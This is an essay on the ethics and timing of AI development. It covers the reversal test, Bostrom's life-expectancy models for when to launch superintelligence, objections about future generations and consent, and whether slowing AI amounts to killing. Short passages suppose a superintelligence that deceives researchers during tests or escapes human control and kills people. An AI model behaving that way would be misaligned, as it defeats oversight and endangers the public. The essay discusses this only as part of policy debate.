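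Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argued that Bostrom and Ord needed to modify their description of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also thought they had missed a way to meet that burden, and that the test was useful in fewer situations than they supposed. He was not convinced by their *Australopithecus* example because people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones, so the cleverer tribe might have lived longer without living more happily. Clarke also distinguished the harmful side effects of a successful enhancement from the harm done by an attempt that goes wrong. Bostrom and Ord had mostly set aside the second kind of harm by assuming a medically safe method.

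Enthusiasts for new technology can be biased too. *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (Hofmann, 2020) contrasts a "progress bias" with the status quo bias that people attribute to sceptics.

### The pace of AI and the level of AI

The test applies most naturally to the pace of AI, which can go up or down by small amounts. In the AP-NORC poll described earlier, 27% of Americans said the pace was about right. Under the test, they need to justify their view, as does any politician who opposes both a pause and a government programme to speed AI up. People who said "too fast" or "too slow" pass easily, since each group would welcome a change in one direction.

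Those who like the present pace have no good equivalent of the appeal to evolution. Competition between companies has shaped the pace, but it rewards profit, and nobody has shown that the most profitable pace is also best for everyone else. Supporters of the present pace could point to transition costs, because companies have signed contracts that assume continued progress, and schools could hardly adapt to anything faster. They could also repeat Belrose's warning that a slowdown might end in a sudden leap. Or they could say that they never claimed to have found the exact optimum, and that anything between half and double the present pace would be about equally good. That last answer seems fair. It would be more suspicious if someone called the pace "about right" one year and again after it had doubled.

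The double reversal test is less damaging here than in the poison story. Suppose a chip shortage is about to halve the pace of AI, and a government offsets it with subsidies. When the shortage ends, AI will advance at twice the old pace unless the government stops paying. It would not be absurd to approve of the subsidies and then want to cancel them, so someone who does may simply prefer the old pace. Bostrom and Ord similarly conclude that people might reasonably take growth hormone to prevent a general decline in height, and stop once the cause of the decline had gone.

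Someone who opposes superintelligence but wouldn't give up the AI she already uses seems to fail the reversal test, because she rejects both more and less AI capability. But in a footnote, Bostrom and Ord concede that the test gives "a less definite verdict" when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability runs from 0 to 100, with today's AI at 30 and superintelligence at 90, and that the best level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Then there is a 2% chance that the best level is within one point of today's AI, and a 60% chance that it is between today's AI and superintelligence. So a person can think superintelligence would go too far without believing that today's level happens to be the best one.

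This defence doesn't justify freezing AI at its current level. If the best level is probably somewhat higher, she should welcome the next small step, which is why the 2023 open letter had difficulty justifying GPT-4 as the limit. She needs the argument from risk, which is that the danger may rise steeply at some unknown point. Her main worry is also probably that superintelligence won't be safe, but the intelligence example assumes that it will be. Answering her requires comparing the danger of building superintelligence with the danger of going without it.

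### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

People who want to stop AI development often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where anyone who refuses to play stays as healthy as before. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without it, she can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation may kill her, but if it succeeds she will live for many more years in better health.

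Bostrom compares ordinary mortality to a disease. About 170,000 people die each day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure nearly everything that kills them, including old age. Without superintelligence, the world would also remain exposed to war, engineered diseases and other dangers that superintelligence might reduce. He concludes that "the baseline is not safe", and that people have to choose between the risks of developing superintelligence and the risks of going without it.

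Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. That is true of each person now alive, but "everyone dies" has a different meaning here, because without superintelligence people die one after another while others are born. In the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, they all die together and nobody comes after them.

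Bostrom deliberately leaves this difference out. He takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who exist now, and puts off an analysis that includes future generations. He also assumes that much longer lives would be good. Bostrom and Ord had already applied the reversal test to people who doubt this. The US President's Council on Bioethics had expressed qualms about greatly extending human life but did not want to shorten it, and Bostrom and Ord asked why the present length should be the right one.

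### 40 years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

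(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This is the threshold *B*/(*B* + *L*) from the discussion of priors, with a benefit of 1,360 extra years and a loss of 40 years. The benefit is 34 times the loss, so the threshold is about 97%.

If superintelligence doesn't solve ageing and people get only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold falls to 33%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 67%. The table shows how much changing the 40-year figure affects the threshold.

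| Years left without superintelligence | Whom or what this could describe | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | An elderly person | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| 40 | Bostrom's average | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 55 | The average, if ordinary medicine adds 15 years | 96.1% | 8.3% |
| 200 | The average, if other research slows ageing | 85.7% | None |

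The baseline hardly matters when 1,400 years of life are at stake, unless people would live extremely long lives anyway. If only 60 years are at stake, it matters more than almost anything else, and 15 years of ordinary medical progress would remove three quarters of the acceptable risk. Anyone who expects moderate benefits from superintelligence therefore needs a good forecast of the world without it.

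Bostrom's 40 years isn't quite such a forecast, because he calculated it from today's life expectancy. He denies that leaving things unchanged is safe, yet his simplest model holds medicine fixed without superintelligence and lets it advance by centuries with it. AI at its present level could presumably speed up medical research too. Bostrom considers this later in the paper, where he says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years even without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive.

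In the model, 1,400 years of life are also 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value their lives this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling the years they have left and dying immediately.

### How long to wait

Governments and companies can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom supposes that the chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same percentage each year, so that it is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) after *t* years. Until the launch, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate is *m*₁, or 1/1,400. If the launch happens at time *t*, the average person can expect to live for

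*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

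For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The expression in brackets is then about 2.7, and the best wait is 9.4 years. By that time the risk has fallen to 19%, and about a fifth of the people in the model have died waiting. They would gain from a still safer launch, but more of them would die before it happened than the extra safety would save. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many other combinations, including these:

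| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if the research works quickly. The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

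Some of these answers are sensitive to the assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero. If people also value extra years less when they already expect a great many, the best delay is 1.1 years.

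The 2.5% death rate matters more, and it makes waiting look worse than it is. Among the world's 8.2 billion people, it would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most people are young or middle-aged and will probably survive the next decade, but Bostrom's model spreads their deaths evenly over time. Replacing 2.5% with the real rate of about 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best delay in the same example from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. Still, the change is large enough that the short delays are not reliable as results about the real population.

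Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, so researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developer has not released it widely, and researchers can test the system itself and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the second phase, 25% a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that.

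Bostrom argues that a pause is most valuable just after AGI arrives, and that the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even be worth speeding up AGI development to reach that point sooner and then pausing, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years and the starting risk is 20%. The best plan is then to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launch, which would still come 3.7 years earlier than it would have without either step.

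Bostrom wants AI development to go faster at one stage and slower at another, which is hard to describe if "the pace of AI" is treated as a single quantity. He therefore passes the reversal test without claiming that the present pace is right. He also departs from both of the usual baselines, since he would move faster than the present trend and then pause at a much higher level of capability than today's. But his plan depends on rapid safety progress after AGI arrives. If researchers learned little from the finished system, or if it could deceive them during tests, rushing to build it would give up years of preparation for no benefit.

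*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a different measure of success. It judges a pause by whether it lowers the total probability of catastrophe, not by whether it raises life expectancy. Waiting can still be harmful on this measure, because the laboratory is exposed to some danger while it learns. In one example, a pause of twelve months cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Bostrom would presumably welcome that pause too. The two measures conflict when the risk is already low. If a year's delay lowered it from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent a tenth of a percentage point of catastrophe risk while about 0.75% of the population died of other causes. Someone who cares only about catastrophe should wait, and someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people alive today should not. (Whether those who delay a launch have killed the people who die in the meantime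 is a separate question.)

### Future generations

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who says that Bostrom greatly influenced his views on AI, was appalled by Bostrom's analysis. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. The omission surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work had helped make the far future a central concern in ethics. In 2003, Bostrom had argued that if future people count, even very long delays could be best as long as they lower the risk of extinction.

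The threshold moves a long way if future people count even a little. Suppose humanity would otherwise stay at its present size for another 10,000 years. Extinction would then also destroy about 10,000 years of future life for each person now alive. If those years count fully, and a successful launch neither lengthens nor improves them, the comparison becomes

(1 − *x*) × 11,400 > 10,040,

and the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 12%. With 100,000 years it is 1.3%. If the 10,000 years count at only a tenth of their value, it is still just 57%. Bostrom could answer that superintelligence might protect future generations from other disasters, which would push the figure back up, but he would need to argue for that separately.

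Other critics pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning. A medieval king with a recipe for immortality that had a 5% chance of working and a 95% chance of killing everyone would have raised his subjects' life expectancy by trying it, but almost certainly none of us would exist. One critic also imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they died. Politicians would surely call this a catastrophe, yet it would barely count as a loss in a calculation that includes only the lives of existing people.

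In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would hold all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated ethical view, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live far in the future. That is true, but as his critic answered, caring less about future people is different from not caring about them at all, and the calculation above shows how much even a modest concern for them can change the result.

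### Consent, and who would gain

Häggström's second complaint is about consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He writes that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would be more likely to think you had lost your mind than to name a percentage.

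When another critic said that the surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that a doctor can still set out the risks to inform it. Someone can likewise study when a launch would be best without saying who should be allowed to decide. This defends the calculation but not the comparison. A heart patient risks her own life, while whoever launches superintelligence operates on 8 billion people, including those who would have refused. (A majority that refuses also decides for a minority, some of whom are dying and would have accepted.)

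Bostrom agrees that people have different interests in the timing. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Under his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person with 10 years left should want to wait about four months, and a person with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, which would favour an earlier launch. He rejects the opposite view, that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and the young have more at stake, because superintelligence might restore the health of the old.

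All this assumes that everybody benefits. Suppose only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest still had 40. The average would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%, but nine in ten people would risk immediate death for no benefit. Bostrom says that questions about which countries or people would gain most are outside the scope of his paper. They seem hard to separate from his conclusion, because the sick and poor people whose interests favour an early launch would gain from it only if they received the treatment.

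Because the model compares average life expectancies, it also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the 40 expected without a launch. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain. Bostrom replies that the model is meant only to show when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

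### From the model to policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by shifting AI development to the military. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He expects readers to remember that superintelligence is like surgery and that launching soon is often best, while Bostrom can always say he was only working out the consequences of one assumption. When a critic made a similar prediction, Bostrom admitted it was plausible.

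Both have a point. The paper's qualifications are clear, but its abstract opens with the flat claim that superintelligence is like risky surgery, not Russian roulette, which is true only if nobody but the living counts. Without that assumption, a more modest claim still holds. Waiting means lives lost, so anyone who wants to hold AI at its present level has to argue that the reduction in risk justifies those deaths, and can't simply call it the safe option.

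Even a reader who accepts the whole model can't use it to defend the present course. "Swift to harbor, slow to berth" requires a developer to stop just when it has the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom prefers that the leading company pause and use its lead for safety work, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends when rivals catch up. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months. That would cover the 3.6 months when safety progress is fastest, but not the 1.3-year pause that is best in many of his scenarios. Rivals would have to agree to wait for the remaining year, or governments would have to make them.

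## The claim that slowing AI kills people

Bostrom counts the people who would die waiting for superintelligence, but he leaves open whether anyone who delayed it would have killed them. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called it "a form of murder" when people die because somebody prevented the AI that would have saved them (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

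Andreessen's examples of preventable deaths included car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said he would have made a powerful case if he had stopped there, before listing "tech ethics" and "risk management" as enemies. His accusation is narrower than the headline of 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* suggests. It is about preventing AI from existing, so it does not cover a law that requires a chatbot to identify itself to customers.

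Andreessen forecasts that slower AI will mean more deaths, and he makes an accusation against whoever slows it. A person can accept the forecast and reject the accusation, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly.

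People who fear AI make the opposite accusation, that building it could kill people. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If he is even roughly right, training such a system is the dangerous act, and a company that declines to train it harms nobody, because it leaves people with the diseases they already had.

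### How many lives a delay would cost

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) makes a more careful case than Andreessen does. Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die during the delay, and faster medical progress might have saved them.

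A billion is too many. About 62 million people die each year, so even if AI would have prevented every death, including those in wars and accidents, a ten-year delay would cost somewhat more than 620 million lives. Barnett's way of comparing the two losses is reasonable, though, and it gives a simple test. Let *d* be the fall in the probability of extinction, *t* the delay in years, and *s* the share of deaths during the delay that AI would have prevented. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

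*d* × 8.2 billion > *s* × *t* × 62 million, that is, when *d* > 0.76% × *s* × *t*.

| Share of deaths AI would have prevented | Fall in risk needed for a 1-year delay | Fall in risk needed for a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 points | 7.6 points |
| Half | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| A tenth | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |

The ten-year delay that Barnett rejects would therefore be worthwhile if AI prevented fewer than about 13% of deaths in its first decade. That is quite possible, given how long drug trials take. Barnett also doubts that a delay would lower the risk by even one percentage point because he expects, as Thierer does, that people will find and fix a technology's faults by using it.

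These sums treat a death from cancer and a death caused by an AI system as equally bad. Calling the deaths "murder" adds a claim about who is responsible for them.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse to hold a man's head under water than to watch him drown without throwing him a life preserver. Philosophers call this the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Those who think the difference matters generally believe that doing harm needs a much stronger justification than allowing it.

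Rachels offers Andreessen the best philosophical support. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. In his best-known example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, finds the child already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. Warren Quinn answered that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one kind of act is generally harder to justify.

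If Rachels is right, Andreessen's accusation covers far more people than he intended. An investor who funds AI-generated video instead of famine relief is also letting people die, and so is nearly everyone else with money to spare.

To apply the distinction to AI, we need a way to tell doing from allowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several, of which four are especially useful here:

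- **Philippa Foot** looks at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it, or fail to stop it themselves.
- **Warren Quinn** asks whether someone's most direct contribution was an action or a failure to act. He makes an exception for a passenger who could stop his train but lets it crush a person on the track because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says the passenger kills, because the train is acting for him.
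- **Jonathan Bennett** considers everything a person could have done at the time. If most of it would have avoided the harm, she did the harm, and if most of it would have led to the harm anyway, she allowed it. He concludes that doing harm is no worse in itself, though it is usually easier to avoid.
- **Fiona Woollard** asks whether a person's behaviour is part of the harmful sequence or only a condition for it. A push is part of the sequence, and a lack of help is normally just a condition. But the absence of a protective barrier can be part of it if the barrier belonged to the victim.

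### Training, stopping and forbidding

Suppose a company trains a frontier model that escapes human control and kills people. Foot's account counts this as doing harm because the company started the sequence, and the other three accounts normally count it as doing harm too. Quinn's train example suggests that the company can do harm even by not acting. If it could shut the system down but leaves it running for the revenue, the system is acting for the company as the train acts for the passenger.

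If rivals were about to train the same model, Bennett's account strangely implies that the company only allowed the resulting deaths, because most of what it could have done would have led to the same deaths. Frances Howard-Snyder objects with the case of an assassin who shoots a man while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to shoot if the first hesitates. The victim would have died anyway, but the first assassin plainly killed him. Similarly, an AI company has still built its system even if a rival would have built the same one.

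Now suppose the company stops voluntarily, and patients die of diseases that its next model would have helped to cure. All four accounts make this a case of allowing harm. The company did not cause the diseases, and most of the things it could do would not cure them. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a mild version, in which a company stops trying to make its models more capable, moves staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if others do not follow. Even Andreessen's wording, about AI that somebody "prevented", fits poorly when a company changes its own plans.

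The accounts differ when a government forbids the training. The government did not cause the diseases either, but it has stopped someone else from working on a cure. Foot has no category for preventing a barrier from going up. Her nearest category is removing a barrier, which she counts as allowing. For Quinn, passing and enforcing a ban is an action. Bennett would point out that most of what Congress could do would leave training legal.

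| Account | A company trains a model that kills people | A company stops, and patients die uncured | A government forbids training, and patients die uncured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Doing | Allowing | Probably allowing |
| Quinn | Doing | Allowing | Doing |
| Bennett | Doing, unless rivals would have caused the same deaths | Allowing | Doing, though no worse for that reason |
| Woollard | Doing | Allowing | Depends on whether the cure belongs to the patients |

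### Blocking a rescue

Andreessen's defenders can draw considerable support from the last column. Some opponents of a pause compare it to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop her from operating. The gunman did not cause the patient's illness, but few people would say that he merely let the patient die.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan examined such cases in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). In one, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net under him and runs off to help others. The man's enemy pulls the net away, and the man dies. The enemy seems to have killed him, despite never touching him. In another case, a client learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to donate a tenth of the client's income to save lives in a poor village. The client phones to cancel the gift, and people die as a result, but he seems only to have let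 them die.

McMahan explains the difference with two conditions. Withdrawing help is merely allowing harm if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and if the help either needs more from him to keep working or has not yet started to work. The man with the accountant meets both conditions, but the enemy fails the first because the firefighter provided the net.

An AI company that stops its own research is like the man with the accountant, because it would have provided the help itself, the help needs years of further work, and no patient is relying on it yet. A government that bans training doesn't meet the first condition, because the research belongs to somebody else. So if McMahan's rule extends to research, a ban looks more like pulling away the net than letting people fall.

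Other philosophers treat blocking a rescue as a separate category. Matthew Hanser holds that preventing people from being saved is normally no worse than letting them die, but is worse if the resources they need do not belong to the person who interferes. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place blocking a rescue between doing harm and allowing it, so people must sacrifice more to avoid blocking a rescue than to carry one out. On either view, a legislature that forbids training owes patients a better reason than a company that gives up its own project, and it can't defend the ban just by saying that the patients die of cancer.

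### A rescue that is uncertain and endangers other people

In an interview published by the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris says that if superintelligence could cure cancer, anyone who slowed it down would essentially be "letting people die". His guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, doubts that it could. She argues that medical knowledge has grown very fast while the number of new treatments reaching patients has stayed flat, so a shortage of intelligence is probably not what holds medicine back. She credits the progress so far to specialised tools trained on good data, such as those that read mammograms.

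Javorsky also compares the more than $540 billion of spending on superintelligence in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion. This comparison is weaker because it sets a whole industry against one public agency, and investors who gave up on AI would not necessarily fund cancer research. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but Amodei's company would gain from the opposite view, and he has offered only a prediction.

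Uncertainty about whether AI would produce cures weakens the accusation but does not remove it. If a net has a one-in-ten chance of holding, someone who pulls it away deprives the person falling of a one-in-ten chance of survival. Legislators who ban AI training could similarly deprive each patient of a small chance of a cure, and the expected number of deaths could still be large across millions of patients.

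It matters more that the rescue has hardly begun. The man in the burning building was already falling toward a net that existed. Nobody has discovered the cures that a ban would delay, and many of the people who would need them are not yet ill. Timothy Hall argues that when someone denies a resource to a person who needs it, much depends on who has a right to it. A patient has a right to medicine she has paid for, but it is hard to see how she could have a right to a discovery no one has made. A ban is more like a council refusing permission for a hospital than like someone stealing the net. We do not usually call such a refusal murder, though people may die because of it and the council may deserve blame.

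In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would end AI's chance to save lives instead of delaying it. He argues that AI has depended on ever more investment, and that once investors lose confidence it may be very hard to start again. If so, a pause would lead to far more deaths than a simple delay would. But an investor who sells his AI shares also contributes to a collapse in investment, and nobody thinks he has killed anyone.

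Frances Kamm's example is closer to AI than the surgeon or the firefighter, because the rescue puts a bystander in danger. A driver is taking five people to hospital for an antivenom they will soon need to stay alive, and he can get there in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. Kamm thinks he is not permitted to do this. If she is right, a police officer who stops the driver has not murdered the five, although the officer has blocked their rescue and they will die.

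If AI could kill people who never agreed to the risk, a government that stops its development is in a position similar to the officer's. Quinn's explanation of why the driver must stop applies here too. If others may kill a person whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his own body. A developer also can't offset the deaths its system causes with an equal number of cures. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill for the view that doing good lacks the special moral weight of doing harm.

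The comparison with the van has its own weaknesses. The driver is certain to kill, while an AI developer only might. Almost everyone is both in the van and on the road, since AI might kill the same people it might cure. If a well-built system lowered everyone's overall risk of dying, it would be hard to say, before the outcome was known, whom its developers had wronged. But it probably wouldn't lower everyone's risk because, as Bostrom accepts, the young and healthy have more to lose from a failed launch than the old and ill.

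Some patients who might benefit from faster AI development don't want it. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of cancer, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries. Yet in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic, she hopes for delays. She doubts that a cure is near, because clinical trials can't run at the speed of a computer, and she thinks institutions are unprepared for AI's other effects. Pierson can accept the risk of waiting only for herself, and another patient with the same mutation might choose differently.

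A government can also make AI development safer without stopping it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how companies build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He concludes that the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. Requiring companies to test a model for an extra six months might lead to deaths, as a speed limit for ambulances might. Even if legislators set such a limit too low, "murder" is the wrong word for their mistake, because they do not intend anyone's death and are trying to prevent other deaths.

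### Whether a government can merely allow something

When Andreessen's defenders call a ban an intervention, they assume that a government without a ban is leaving things alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked this kind of assumption in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. The state had also made the law of property and contract, and enforced it with courts and police. Sunstein argued that the judges treated that law as if it were part of nature, so they saw bargaining under it as neutral and a limit on hours as interference.

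Likewise, a company can train an AI model because the state keeps trespassers out of its data centre, enforces its contracts for chips and prosecutes anyone who steals its software. Congress leaves all of this in place when it passes no AI law. Barnett says that caution is not an obvious default because imposing it takes coercion, and that he prefers "a presumption of liberty, not caution". Sunstein's argument suggests that the present arrangement also relies on coercion, although most people notice that coercion less.

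Barnett could reply that the law can protect a right without having created it. People had a right not to be killed before any legislature banned homicide, and he might say the same about the freedom to use one's own property. That reply preserves the distinction between a state's acts and its omissions, but makes it depend on which rights exist before the law. It is much more plausible that a right not to be killed does than that a right to train a model of any size does. So anyone who says that a government does nothing by allowing AI still has to defend the rights the government enforces while allowing it.

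Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule went further in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). Some economists had estimated that each execution deterred many murders. If that was true, Sunstein and Vermeule argued, a state that refused to execute murderers could not excuse itself by saying it had only failed to prevent the extra killings. They reasoned that a government, unlike a private person, always has to choose among policies for regulating other people, and is responsible for the results of whichever it picks. They concluded that the distinction between acts and omissions does not apply to governments as it does to individuals.

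The legal scholar Carol Steiker replied that an execution is a deliberate killing by the state and wrongs the person killed in a way that failing to deter a murderer does not. Her reply seems right. A government that seized a healthy man and used his organs to save five patients could not defend itself by saying that every health policy leads to some deaths. Individuals also always have to choose among options, but this does not mean they kill everyone they fail to save from drowning.

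But Steiker's reply helps less with AI than with executions. Congress does not itself kill patients by banning training or accident victims by permitting it. It decides what companies may do, and other people live or die partly because of that decision. For such choices Sunstein and Vermeule are probably close to the truth, and a legislator should give much the same weight to deaths from a disaster she failed to prevent as to deaths caused by her delaying a cure. McMahan, who had carefully worked out the rules for withdrawing aid, had his own doubts about their importance. On the last page of his 1993 article he asked whether how someone acts on a single occasion could really matter more than the whole of the life that is lost.

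### Where the baseline decides the answer

The distinction between killing people and failing to save them gives fairly clear answers for companies. A developer that stops its own research has not killed the patients it might have helped, but a developer whose system kills people has itself killed them, even if a competitor was only a week behind in building a similar system.

Whether a ban counts as doing harm or allowing it depends on what the government is supposed to be interfering with. Kamm argues that, except when a harm has more than one sufficient cause, the right baseline for telling doing from allowing is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. Camilla Colombo objects that this already assumes a particular account of the distinction. Even if Kamm is right, her rule makes continued AI development the baseline, because development continues if the legislature does not intervene,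 and so the ban counts as the act. A supporter of the ban will start instead from a world in which nobody has yet exposed the public to superintelligence, and will say that the company is acting and the government is protecting people from it.

Each side can then accuse the other of killing people. Under Barnett's test, if AI would prevent half of all deaths, a five-year ban has to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.9 percentage points to save more lives than are lost to the delay. Calling the ban "murder" or "protection" does not help anyone estimate whether it would, because neither word is evidence that AI would save lives or that the danger is real.

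## Frequent small model releases and company safety rules

A ban passed by Congress would change the rules on a known date, whereas AI companies make their systems more capable through a long series of releases, few of which look like a departure from what came before. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, described the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, as "delivering a small Intelligence gain".

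Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, and Fortune (2026) counted four of the company's cheaper Flash models in 106 days. But in early September Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, because its rivals had been releasing models too.

MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the index as of 7 June 2026 and indicates roughly how large one step is.

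| Model | Score | Gain over the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 53.6 | |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 4.1 |

Suppose a regulator reviewed any model that scored at least five points above the company's previous one. The regulator would review none of these upgrades, even though GPT-5.5 scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex. After ten upgrades of 3.3 points each, a company would have gained 33 points without a review.

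The regulator could compare each model with the last one it reviewed instead of the last one released. If it had reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have to review GPT-5.5. But if it only asked whether GPT-5.5 was much more dangerous than the last model it had approved, it could keep approving models indefinitely.

### The heap paradox

This is a version of an ancient Greek puzzle. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. Similarly, someone could argue that today's best model is acceptable, and that if a model is acceptable, so is one that scores three points higher. Repeating the second step enough times leads to the conclusion that superintelligence is acceptable too.

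The argument also works in reverse. If superintelligence is unacceptable, and any model slightly weaker than an unacceptable one is also unacceptable, then a pocket calculator is unacceptable. Both sides can use this reasoning, so it can't favor either of them.

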